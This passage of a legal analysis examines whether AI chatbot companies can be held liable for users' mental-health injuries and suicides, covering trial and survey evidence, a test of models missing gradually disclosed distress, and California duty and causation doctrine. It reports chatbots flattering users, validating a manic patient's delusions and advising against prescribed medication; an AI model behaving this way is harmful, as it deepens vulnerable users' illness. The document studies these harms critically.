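Randomized trials give the clearest evidence of cause because their groups differ at the start only by chance, but what a trial can prove depends on what the researchers compared. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts a user as harmed if she is worse off than she would have been without the AI companion or with a more responsibly designed one. A plaintiff who challenges a design choice needs evidence that the user would have been better off with the more responsibly designed companion.

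In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or a control group. After 21 days, they found no significant effect on the users' social health or relationships.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal. Neither had a significant effect on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, but the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so this finding, like a survey's, does not establish that heavier use was the cause.

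Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the trial closest to the plaintiffs' theory, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less relationship-seeking. At the warm end, it joked, claimed to have feelings and signaled a personal investment in the user. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths of this trait for a month of short weekday conversations. The warmer versions raised users' sadness at parting by 6 points on a 100-point scale and made them want future AI companionship more. These effects peaked at a moderate strength and then fell. The warmer versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

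For every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a warm version of the chatbot, rather than political ones with a cold version, one extra person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Combined with the odds ratio of 1.70 that Kirk and colleagues report, this implies a relative risk of about 1.5. Under the formula, that gives a probability of causation of roughly one in three, so group figures alone would not get a plaintiff above 50 percent, even for this mild sign of dependence. Giving the model access to earlier chats had little effect on most outcomes, and a company would certainly cite that finding against Leah's claim about memory.

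A plaintiff can answer that the exposure was very limited. The whole month included less than four hours of conversation, while Zane Shamblin's parents say his final exchange alone lasted four hours. The participants were also members of the general public, and no ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal people to a chatbot that might make them worse. Trials can therefore test possible steps toward serious injury, such as attachment, but not the deaths and psychotic episodes in the lawsuits.

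Sycophancy may be one such step. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults. Those given a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

### Surveys and the problem of reverse causation

Surveys can follow more people for longer, but their participants choose how much to use a chatbot. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people and found that the odds of at least moderate depression were 29 percent higher among daily AI users. Putting 1.29 into the formula gives 22 percent, which is slightly too high because odds ratios overstate relative risk when a condition is common.

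It also assumes that the AI use came first. Perlis and colleagues write that their results fit equally well with reverse causation, in which depression leads people to use AI more. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026) describes how the same team tried to address this problem by using repeated surveys to imitate a randomized experiment. Using AI several times a week made no significant difference to later depression scores. The estimate was 0.18 points lower on a 27-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants returned for the follow-up, and the team could not exclude harm to vulnerable people. Both studies counted AI use of any sort, including for work.

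In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. They found some evidence that more chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single-question measure, and that feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use. On their broader measure of social connection, however, chatbot use did not predict a significant decline.

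Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. But the researchers measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the data cannot show which of the three changed first. Nearly two-thirds of the original users had also dropped out.

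Reverse causation does not by itself clear a company. A person may turn to a chatbot because she is lonely, and using it may then make her lonelier. The chatbot would be a factual cause of the added loneliness but not of the loneliness she started with, and her expert would have to separate the two.

### Patients, and the companies' own counts

Clinical reports describe injuries much closer to those in the lawsuits. Researchers in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Futurism reports that they found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* describes 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful, most often because delusions worsened or took firmer hold. These figures cannot establish a relative risk, because staff presumably noted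 chatbot use only when it came up and the researchers had no comparison group of similar patients who did not use chatbots.

A single case can show much more about mechanism. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, obtained a transcript from a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, ChatGPT told him, "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." It also played down the possibility of mania, although it advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. The two psychiatrists still considered the drugs the more likely cause and called any contribution from the chatbot speculative. A defense expert would reason the same way about any plaintiff whose injury had another plausible cause.

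*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that case reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce delusions but "cannot establish that chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis". That seems right for general causation. But once other research has shown that chatbot conversations can cause the injury, a good case report can support a finding about the person it describes.

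The largest numbers come from OpenAI, which estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as Peart and colleagues report. Shah and Morrin put the second group at 560,000 people, which implies about 1.2 million in the first. These are counts of people in crisis who use ChatGPT, and any product with hundreds of millions of users would have large counts. Without the rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT, they are not evidence that it made anyone ill.

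Chatbots may also help some users and harm others. In a British poll that Peart and colleagues cite, 20 percent of people who had used chatbots for their mental health thought doing so had helped them avoid a potential crisis, while 9 percent reported that a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. If both groups are right, studies that average across users could easily find no effect.

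### Whether safeguards weaken over a long conversation

Plaintiffs who allege cumulative harm often argue that a chatbot's protections fail gradually. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Peart and colleagues tested the related problem of whether a model detects distress that a user reveals a little at a time.

Researchers wrote a 21-message conversation about everyday tasks and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as poor sleep or withdrawal from friends. They put all five signs in the last message of one version and spread them through the other, one at every fifth message. Mental health support workers set the minimum acceptable response for each scenario, and the researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models.

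| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Because the user's words were otherwise nearly identical, the drop comes almost entirely from the spacing. This is strong evidence that a gradual conversation weakens a model's response, which is one link in the plaintiffs' causal chain. Because no real user was involved, it is not evidence for the next link, that the weaker response causes an injury. The researchers also ran the models in mid-2026 without the companies' system instructions, memory or separate safety filters. Most of the suits concern earlier models that had those features, so an expert would have to explain why the result applies to those models.

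### What a complete log adds

After most suicides, investigators have to reconstruct the person's last months from relatives, medical records and perhaps a note. Even trained observers miss a great deal. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, 88 percent of whom staff had judged to be at low or no immediate risk when they last saw them. A chat log records what the person wrote before anyone knew the outcome, and it may be unusually candid. In a screening study, participants who believed that a virtual interviewer was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves.

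A log also lets an expert put events in order. The chatbot may have introduced a strange belief that appears first in one of its replies, but it can at most have reinforced one that appears first in the user's messages. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a hospital with delusions after a week of confusion and sleeplessness. Her phone held thousands of messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. Timing would not settle her case, because she also had a fever and a racing heart, and her doctors investigated physical causes.

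An expert can measure escalation more easily from a chat log than from anyone's memory. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point, so an expert should look for a trend. Changes to the product can also provide evidence. The Raines allege that OpenAI loosened its rules on suicide content in February 2025, midway through Adam's use. An expert could compare ChatGPT's replies to similar messages before and after that date and check whether Adam's own messages changed soon afterward. His condition may also have been changing for other reasons, so the comparison could at most suggest that the looser rules affected him.

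Users sometimes also give their reasons. In Shah and Morrin's case, the ChatGPT transcript contains advice against the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed, and the patient said that a chatbot's advice had influenced his decision to refuse the drug. Together, the transcript and his statement are good evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the refusal, but much weaker evidence that it contributed to the psychosis, which followed heavy drug use.

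A chat log can mislead a reader who doesn't know what else was happening in the user's life. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe treating a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had already diagnosed psychosis. Someone who read only those conversations could easily conclude that they had caused the illness. A gap of several days in a log may mean that the user was with friends or was too unwell to type. A log may also leave out some of the user's conversations with chatbots. Shah and Morrin had access to only one conversation and could not rule out that the patient had asked for supportive replies in another.

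### Replaying the conversation through an altered model

A log cannot show what would have happened with a different chatbot, but an expert can send the same messages to one. The patient in Shah and Morrin's report tried this informally by giving the same prompt to another language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. One reply proves little, but an expert could systematically send Leah's 3,000 messages to a version of her chatbot without the memory feature.

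The expert would first run the unaltered chatbot to check that the setup reproduces the kind of replies Leah received. She would then change only the feature that Leah calls defective and run each version many times, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. Peart and colleagues repeated each of their conversations 30 to 100 times. They used another model to classify the replies, and one of the researchers checked a sample of 80 without knowing which version each came from.

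Kirk and colleagues could adjust a single trait precisely only because they had the model's internal weights. To do the same with ChatGPT or Gemini, a plaintiff would have to obtain the old model and its settings from the company in discovery, assuming the company still has them.

The more basic problem is that the user in a replay cannot react to what the model writes. When a model in the tests by Peart and colleagues asked how the user was feeling, the scripted reply was about the task. Leah wrote message 1,801 in response to what her chatbot had actually written. Once the altered version writes something else, her remaining 1,199 messages are replies to text it did not write.

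An expert can avoid this by testing one reply at a time and restoring the real history before each message. But the altered chatbot would then be continuing a conversation that the original had shaped, which may make the two look more alike than they are. Researchers sometimes have a second model play the user instead. In court, though, a simulated Leah who calls a friend after a refusal would only reflect the expert's assumptions about her, and a judge might find the simulation as speculative as the expert's projections in *Sargon*.

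California also requires that experts in the field generally accept a new scientific technique before a jury can hear its results. The California Supreme Court left that rule in place in *Sargon*, and a company could well invoke it against a replay. A judge might also admit the replay as evidence of what the altered chatbot would have written but exclude the opinion that Leah would have stayed well. To support that opinion, her expert would need evidence about Leah herself, such as an earlier occasion when someone urged her to get help and she did.

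## Duty of care and foreseeable harm

A plaintiff who proves that a chatbot made her ill must also establish duty and proximate cause to hold the company liable in negligence. Both depend on whether the company could have foreseen harm, and judges sometimes conflate the two.

### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

The judge decides whether a duty exists for a whole class of cases. In *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), the California Supreme Court explained that the judge considers whether a general kind of careless conduct is likely enough to lead to a general kind of harm. The jury usually decides whether the particular defendant could have foreseen the particular plaintiff's injury, as part of breach or proximate cause.

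In *Schwartz v. Helms Bakery* (1967), a car hit a child who was crossing the street to a bakery truck. The Supreme Court of California decided the question of duty itself, holding that street vendors owe ordinary care to the children they sell to. It left a jury to decide whether this vendor had been careless and whether that carelessness had proximately caused the injury.

The division matters in the coordinated ChatGPT cases because a ruling that OpenAI owed its users no duty could end most of the negligence claims at once, whereas a verdict on proximate cause would settle only one plaintiff's case.

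The third Restatement uses the risk standard for proximate cause. Section 29 limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (reproduced in Reynolds and Scales, 2010, a guide for defense lawyers). In the Restatement's best-known example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing her the gun was careless because she might have shot someone, and a broken toe does not result from that risk. The US Supreme Court described proximate cause in similar terms in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), excerpted in *Scope of the Risk* from H2O's online casebook, and said the requirement excludes results so loosely connected to the conduct that they are "mere fortuity".

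Suppose the company that makes Leah's chatbot carelessly added a feature that keeps distressed users talking. Adding it was careless because the feature may deepen their despair, so Leah's depression falls within that risk. If she had instead fallen down the stairs while typing, the feature might still be a but-for cause, but the company would not be liable for the fall.

The risk standard suits most chatbot plaintiffs because they allege the same harms that they say made the design careless. It would not help a plaintiff who proved only a breach that risked a different harm. If a company was careless only in letting its chatbot give inaccurate drug information, a user who became emotionally dependent on the chatbot could not recover for the dependence.

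### California's default rule

In California, a company that denies owing a duty of care is asking for an exception to the general rule. The leading case is *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest severed tendons and nerves in his hand on a cracked faucet handle. His host had known about the crack for two weeks and had not warned him. Under the older rules, she owed a social guest very little. The Supreme Court of California abandoned those rules and applied an 1872 statute that makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. It said courts should make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them.

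To decide whether to make one, a judge weighs the *Rowland* factors:

- how foreseeable the harm was, and how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury
- the moral blame attached to the conduct
- the policy of preventing future harm
- the burden of a duty on the defendant, and its consequences for the community
- the availability, cost and prevalence of insurance

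To argue against a duty of care, a chatbot company would probably rely most on the weak connection between its conduct and the injury, and on the consequences for the community of imposing a duty. Months of the user's own life separate the chatbot's design from the injury. If fear of liability led companies to shut down every sad conversation, they would also cut off the people who say a chatbot helped them through a crisis. Plaintiffs have better arguments on foreseeability and prevention, since only the company can change the model.

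California has applied the default rule to harm done through words. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials had allegedly written glowing references for a former employee that left out complaints of sexual misconduct. He was later accused of molesting a student at his next school. The student had never seen the letters and had no special relationship with the writers. The California Supreme Court held that the writers could still owe her a duty not to mislead if their misrepresentations created a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury. It did not extend that duty to someone who merely stays silent.

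The third Restatement draws a similar distinction. As Stapleton (2009) explains, section 7 presumes a duty where a person's conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Someone who did not create the risk generally has no duty to step in unless there is a special relationship. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that the *Rowland* factors can limit a duty to protect but cannot create one.

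Much depends on whether a court sees the chatbot as having worsened the user's condition or as having failed to rescue him. The presumption in section 7 covers only physical harm, so it helps the family of someone who died more than a user whose only injury is a delusion.

### The duty ruling in Garcia

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the best-known ruling on a chatbot company's duty, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied Florida law. In that state, a person who ordinarily has no duty to prevent a suicide can take one on by taking custody and control of someone. Megan Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son and relied instead on Character Technologies' control over its app. Judge Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for this theory.

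She instead found a duty under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), which arose when a man's trenching machine hit an underground cable after the utility had marked where it was safe to dig. The Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever an activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", which it also called a zone of risk. Under a later decision, the defendant must also be in a position to control the risk.

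Garcia alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers because Google employees had warned, before the founders left to start their company, that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text. Assuming that such allegations were true, Conway held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk they could control by releasing the app, and therefore had a duty to reduce that risk or ensure sufficient precautions. Conway's reasoning concerns the product's release to the public and does not depend on what Sewell Setzer typed.

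In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman called the decision extremely dangerous for the AI industry. Goldman quoted its key sentence on duty and predicted that the parties would contest it at summary judgment, but they settled first.

Conway did not explain in the order why Florida courts look for custody in suicide cases if releasing a risky product is enough to create a duty. One answer is that the custody cases concern people who failed to stop a suicide, whereas Garcia alleged that the app itself had harmed her son. That distinction seems sound, but a later court would have to draw it.

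Conway held only that Garcia had alleged enough to proceed. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project overstated the ruling when they announced in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that all four defendants "had a legal duty to prevent" foreseeable harms to young people. A Character.AI spokesperson, quoted by Legal Newsline, stressed that the court was not ready to rule on all of the company's arguments.

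### Users who are unusually vulnerable

Many of the users in these cases were already lonely or ill, and a company may argue that an ordinary adult would not have been harmed. Under section 31 of the third Restatement, a careless defendant is liable for all the harm they cause, even if the victim's existing physical or mental condition made it worse. If a careless cyclist knocks over a man with brittle bones, the cyclist pays for all the fractures, even if most people would only have been bruised.

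Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a suit filed in San Francisco in July 2026. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened the delusions he shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If he proves that OpenAI was careless and that this made him worse, OpenAI can't escape liability by showing that the same replies wouldn't have harmed a healthy user.

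A plaintiff who was already mentally ill must still prove that OpenAI was careless. Section 31 does not help him prove that, and it does not make OpenAI pay for the illness he already had. But some mental illness is predictable among so many users, and OpenAI's own estimate of how many show possible signs of psychosis or mania is good evidence that it can foresee having vulnerable users. OpenAI published the estimate in October 2025, six months after Adam Raine's death, so plaintiffs injured before it was published need other evidence of what OpenAI knew.

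### Foreseeing harm at design time and during the conversation

A chatbot company has information about its users in general, like the knowledge of drivers that a carmaker must use to judge risk before it sells a car. It also learns about individual users over many conversations, as a therapist learns about a patient over many sessions. A plaintiff can base her case on either kind of information.

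To show that the harm was foreseeable, Garcia relied mainly on the chatbot's design. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes her argument that the defendants designed a chatbot that they knew, or should have known, would sexualize a minor and encourage his suicide. Zane Shamblin's parents also rely on what OpenAI knew about their son. According to McGuireWoods, they allege that OpenAI was negligent because it accumulated extensive data about his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT continued to validate him.

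Leah's six months show how much the second kind of information can change:

| Point in the conversation | What Leah has disclosed | What the company could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Message 50, first month | She wants recipes and help with a job application | Only what it knows about users in general, some of whom are ill or will become dependent |
| Message 900, second month | She has stopped seeing friends and stays up late to talk to the chatbot | Growing isolation and dependence, with serious illness possible but unlikely |
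| Message 1,800, fourth month | She is thinking about suicide | Serious harm to Leah herself |
| Message 2,700, sixth month | She has mentioned suicide in many sessions, ignored every hotline referral and stopped going to work | Serious harm, and little chance that another referral will help |

The company owes the same duty of reasonable care at all four points, but how much care is reasonable changes. At message 50, Leah can complain only about the design. By message 2,700, a jury could easily find it careless to send one more hotline number and carry on as before.

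Message 900 is the hard case. Peart and colleagues found that models respond much worse to signs of distress when a user reveals them gradually, so a company might truthfully say that its system detected nothing. The harm could still be foreseeable, because foreseeability depends on what a reasonably careful company would have noticed, and a company that knows its model misses gradual decline may have to make up for that weakness. But many people go through a lonely month, and a jury that knows what happened to Leah may see a warning that nobody could have recognized at the time.

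When harm is cumulative, the company often has its clearest knowledge of the danger only late in the conversation. If the company was careful until message 1,800 and careless afterward, Leah can recover only for the harm that the later carelessness added, and she had lost touch with her friends well before then. A claim about the chatbot's design covers the whole six months, but the company knew nothing about her in particular when it designed the product. Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to plead both the design claim and the claim about later carelessness.

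### Whether an automated flag counts as knowledge

The table is based on the assumption that the company knows what Leah typed, although no employee may have read it. The law ordinarily treats a company as knowing what its employees and other agents learn in their work. Under the third Restatement of Agency, a computer program cannot be an agent, so a software warning does not automatically count as the company's knowledge the way an employee's discovery would.

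People sometimes learn of the danger. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports on a suit by a woman, filed under the name Doe, who alleges that she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse about a user and that OpenAI called it "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. If she can prove this, she will not need any theory about software to show that OpenAI knew of the danger. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that people at outside companies read millions of conversations. Even if that is true, an injured user would have to show that somebody read her conversations.

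The 38 flags that Google's systems allegedly raised on Jonathan Gavalas's account are harder to classify. Google could argue that a flag is only a statistical guess, that many are false alarms, and that treating each one as knowledge would penalize companies for monitoring. His father could answer that Google installed the software to find users in danger, so it can't ignore the flags and then claim it didn't know.

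In an ordinary negligence claim, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company actually knew of the danger, only that it should have known. A series of ignored flags is strong evidence of that. A company also gains little legal protection by shutting off its detection software, because it can still be liable for dangers that reasonable monitoring would have found. Actual knowledge matters more for punitive damages, which in California generally require proof that the defendant consciously disregarded a danger or acted with similar fault.

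What the company should have done about a flag is a question of breach, and the answer will depend partly on how many users are flagged. By OpenAI's estimates, roughly 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes on each would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time reviewers, before counting any false alarms. OpenAI could probably afford that, but users would lose privacy. A jury might instead find that reasonable care required only an automatic change in the chatbot's behavior, which would cost far less.

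### Whether a long conversation creates a special relationship

If the company failed to rescue a user from a danger it did not create, the plaintiff generally has to show that the company and the user had a special relationship, like the one between a hospital and its patient. The main obstacle in California is the state supreme court's decision in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, 24, had received counseling from pastors at the church. In March 1979 he survived a suicide attempt and told two of the pastors that he was sorry it had failed. They told nobody else because they assumed the hospital staff already knew. Nally died by suicide on April 1.

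Nally's parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. An appeals court agreed that counselors who are not therapists must refer suicidal people to professionals. The California Supreme Court reversed, holding that neither foreseeing the harm nor knowing of the danger is enough to create a special relationship. Courts in the state had imposed a duty to prevent suicide only on hospitals and psychiatrists treating a patient, and the pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings.

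The court also considered the connection between the pastors' conduct and the death "tenuous at best". Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally in his last weeks, often at the pastors' urging, and his parents had rejected advice to have him hospitalized. The court feared that a duty to refer would stifle free and religious counseling and deter people from confiding in anyone.

Justice Marcus Kaufman, joined by one colleague, agreed that the church should win but thought it owed Nally a duty. He cited evidence that its counselors claimed to be able to treat severe depression and even schizophrenia, and he compared Nally's trust in them to a patient's. In his view, they had to advise a suicidal man to see a doctor, and they had done so. He accused the majority of confusing duty with proximate cause by treating a weak causal link as a reason to find no duty.

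A chatbot company can rely on much of the majority's reasoning. It cannot restrain a user or commit him to a hospital, and his disclosures, however extensive, give it only knowledge. Users might also stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them. OpenAI has already rejected the comparison with therapists when asking federal courts to dismiss the suits over the British Columbia shooting, which concern harm to other people. It denied having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

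But several of the Nally court's reasons don't fit a chatbot company. The majority wanted to protect "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial relationships", whereas OpenAI and Character Technologies sell subscriptions. The majority also noted that California exempts clergy from the licensing rules for counselors. Nally's parents and doctors knew that he was suicidal, but a chatbot user may tell no one else. According to Garcia's complaint, Sewell Setzer's therapist did not know that he used Character.AI.

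The majority also left open the liability of counselors who "hold themselves out as professionals". One character Sewell talked to was presented as a licensed therapist. A plaintiff could argue for such liability against a company that offers characters like this, but less easily against one that tells users to seek professional help.

A later decision is more favorable to plaintiffs. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that universities have a special relationship with their students during classes and similar activities. The court looked for one party who depends on another that controls the means of protection, and noted that the party with the duty often benefits from the relationship. A company that profits from a user's dependence and can change every reply he receives fits that description fairly well. But the court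 also said that such relationships have defined boundaries and protect a limited group, which is hard to say of a service open to almost anyone.

*Nally* will probably prevent California judges from requiring every chatbot company to rescue every suicidal user. It is a much weaker defense when the plaintiff alleges that the chatbot's replies made the user worse, because the plaintiff can then rely on the default rule in *Rowland*. The plaintiff needs a special relationship mainly to claim that the company should have alerted a relative or sent help. A court that based this relationship on dependence would have to decide when it began, and Leah became dependent too gradually for anyone to tie its start to a particular message.

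## Suicide as an intervening act

A family that proves duty, breach and factual cause can still lose if the court decides that the death was the user's own doing. Under the traditional rule, often called the suicide rule, suicide is a superseding cause, an intervening act that ends the defendant's responsibility. The reasoning is that someone who understands what he is doing and freely and deliberately chooses to die is the only one responsible for his death. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases allege that months of conversation shaped that choice.

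### The old rule and its exceptions

The main California authority is *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 Court of Appeal decision. Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that the defendants had threatened and accused him to humiliate him before friends, relatives and business associates, and that the distress drove him to suicide. The trial judge dismissed the suit. No California court had decided whether a family could recover damages for such a suicide, so the appeals court examined why older decisions had denied recovery. It suspected that they reflected the attitude of English common law, which made suicide a felony and punished it by taking the dead man's property. Suicide has never been a crime in California, so the court felt free to reconsider those decisions.

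The California Court of Appeal kept the rule that suicide is an intervening act in negligence cases, but allowed an exception. If the defendant's carelessness leaves a person distressed but still able to decide against suicide, the death is his own independent act. If the carelessness causes a mental illness that produces an uncontrollable impulse, the defendant may be liable. Section 455 of the second Restatement, which repeats a section of the first almost word for word, has a similar exception and also covers someone too delirious or insane to realize what he is doing. The court rejected some courts' narrower view that a person who knew what he was doing had necessarily acted voluntarily, because he might know and still be unable to stop himself.

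The court went further where the defendant intended to cause the victim serious mental distress and succeeded. That defendant is liable for the victim's suicide if the distress was a substantial factor in causing it, even if the victim was entirely sane and the defendant did not foresee the death. The court also cited decisions in which the defendant had a special duty toward the person who died, such as a hospital that failed to guard a suicidal patient. A voluntary suicide did not excuse the hospital, because the patient's own act was what it was supposed to guard against.

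Whether a chatbot company has this kind of special duty depends on the arguments about special relationships, and *Nally* makes that duty hard to establish in California. The exception for intended distress is also a poor fit, because the plaintiffs themselves say that a sycophantic chatbot comforts and flatters the user and that the company's aim was to keep him talking. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that in *Garcia*, Judge Conway let the wrongful death claim proceed but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Kenneth Nally's parents had also based a wrongful death claim on intentionally inflicted distress, and they lost it along with their other claims.

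A plaintiff could reply that intent in tort law includes results that the defendant knows are substantially certain. A company with hundreds of millions of users may be practically certain that some of them will be harmed. But the third Restatement's commentary would limit this kind of intent to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular person or someone in a small group. Without that limit, the law would treat every carmaker as intending the crashes that some of its cars are sure to have.

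A plaintiff who can prove real intent can hold a defendant liable for distant consequences. *Defendants are subject to a broad liability standard* (Axelrad, 2026) describes a California case, *Fisher v. Fisher*, in which two brothers allegedly made a false police report about their mother's death. A third brother relapsed into alcoholism and died in a drunk-driving crash. The jury held the two liable, although his own drinking and driving came between the report and his death. His death was an accident, so the case did not involve the suicide rule.

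Most chatbot families will therefore have to rely on the uncontrollable impulse and allege it early. In *Tate*, the California Court of Appeal agreed that the complaint was inadequate, partly because the negligence claim did not allege such an impulse, and sent the case back so the family could amend the complaint. A judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases could require the same allegation. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) notes that the *Shamblin* complaint already alleges that ChatGPT caused both mental illness and suicide, which is at least the beginning of such a claim.

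### Asking which risk made the conduct wrongful

Section 34 of the third Restatement applies the risk standard to intervening acts, so whether the act was voluntary no longer decides legal causation. Speeding is careless because the driver may hit someone, and it is doubtful that an injured pedestrian's later suicide is part of that risk. A user's suicide is plainly part of the risk created when a company carelessly removes a safeguard against suicide.

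The Washington Supreme Court's *Scott v. Amazon.com* (2026) shows the difference this can make in a product case. Four people aged 17 to 27 died by suicide using a lethal product they had bought from Amazon. Their families allege that parents had been alerting the company to such deaths since 2018, that its website recommended other items that would help a buyer carry out a suicide, and that it deleted reviews by grieving relatives. A state appeals court threw out the suits, relying on *Arsnow v. Red Top Cab* (1930). In that case, a taxi badly injured a man who later died by suicide, and his widow could not recover for his death because she failed to show delirium or an uncontrollable impulse.

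On February 19, 2026, the Washington Supreme Court reinstated the suits without dissent. The majority relied on a 1971 decision, *Hunt v. King County*, which had explained the result in the taxi case on the ground that suicide was not a reasonable risk of the careless driving. In *Hunt* itself, a hospital had to take care because it knew that its patient was suicidal. The families alleged that Amazon had similar knowledge. The majority held that on such facts suicide is not a superseding cause as a matter of law, and left a jury to decide whether the deaths were a foreseeable result of the sales.

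Three weeks later the Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the western states, relied on *Scott* when it revived a similar suit, *McCarthy v. Amazon*. The trial judge had ruled that a missing warning could not have been a proximate cause. The law firm Dechert (2024) explains that the label already warned of the danger and that the buyers had chosen the product because it was dangerous. That reasoning would be much weaker in a chatbot case, because few people download a chatbot for its dangers and a warning about dependence might tell them something new.

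*Scott* does not bind courts in California or Florida, and it decided only that the families could proceed. It also did not abolish the old rule. The majority said that the taxi case "does not control", so a defendant whose carelessness had nothing to do with suicide can still invoke that case. In a separate opinion, Justice González thought the allegations about Amazon's recommendation algorithm went beyond carelessness and could support a finding of reckless or intentional conduct. A chatbot plaintiff could cite that opinion to argue that a company is responsible for what its software steers people toward.

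Amazon allegedly supplied the means of suicide to people who were already considering it, whereas most chatbot plaintiffs say that the user came for homework help or company and that the despair grew later. If that is true, the chatbot contributed more to the decision than Amazon did, which helps the plaintiffs. The defendants can respond that experts will dispute the effect of a conversation, while nobody doubts that Amazon's product was lethal. The chatbot plaintiffs have better evidence of foreseeability than the Amazon plaintiffs. EPIC's *Washington Supreme Court Allows Suicide Kit Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* recounts the privacy group's argument that Amazon's data on its customers gave it insight into how they would use their purchases. A chatbot company may have the user's own statements that he wants to die.

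Judges in the best-known chatbot cases have so far ruled on questions other than suicide as an intervening act, such as duty in *Garcia* and, in *Lyons*, the parallel state case. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that the families do not yet know whether OpenAI is liable.

### The company's argument, premise by premise

A chatbot company can argue that it is not liable for a user's suicide because the act was voluntary, and voluntary acts break the chain of causation.

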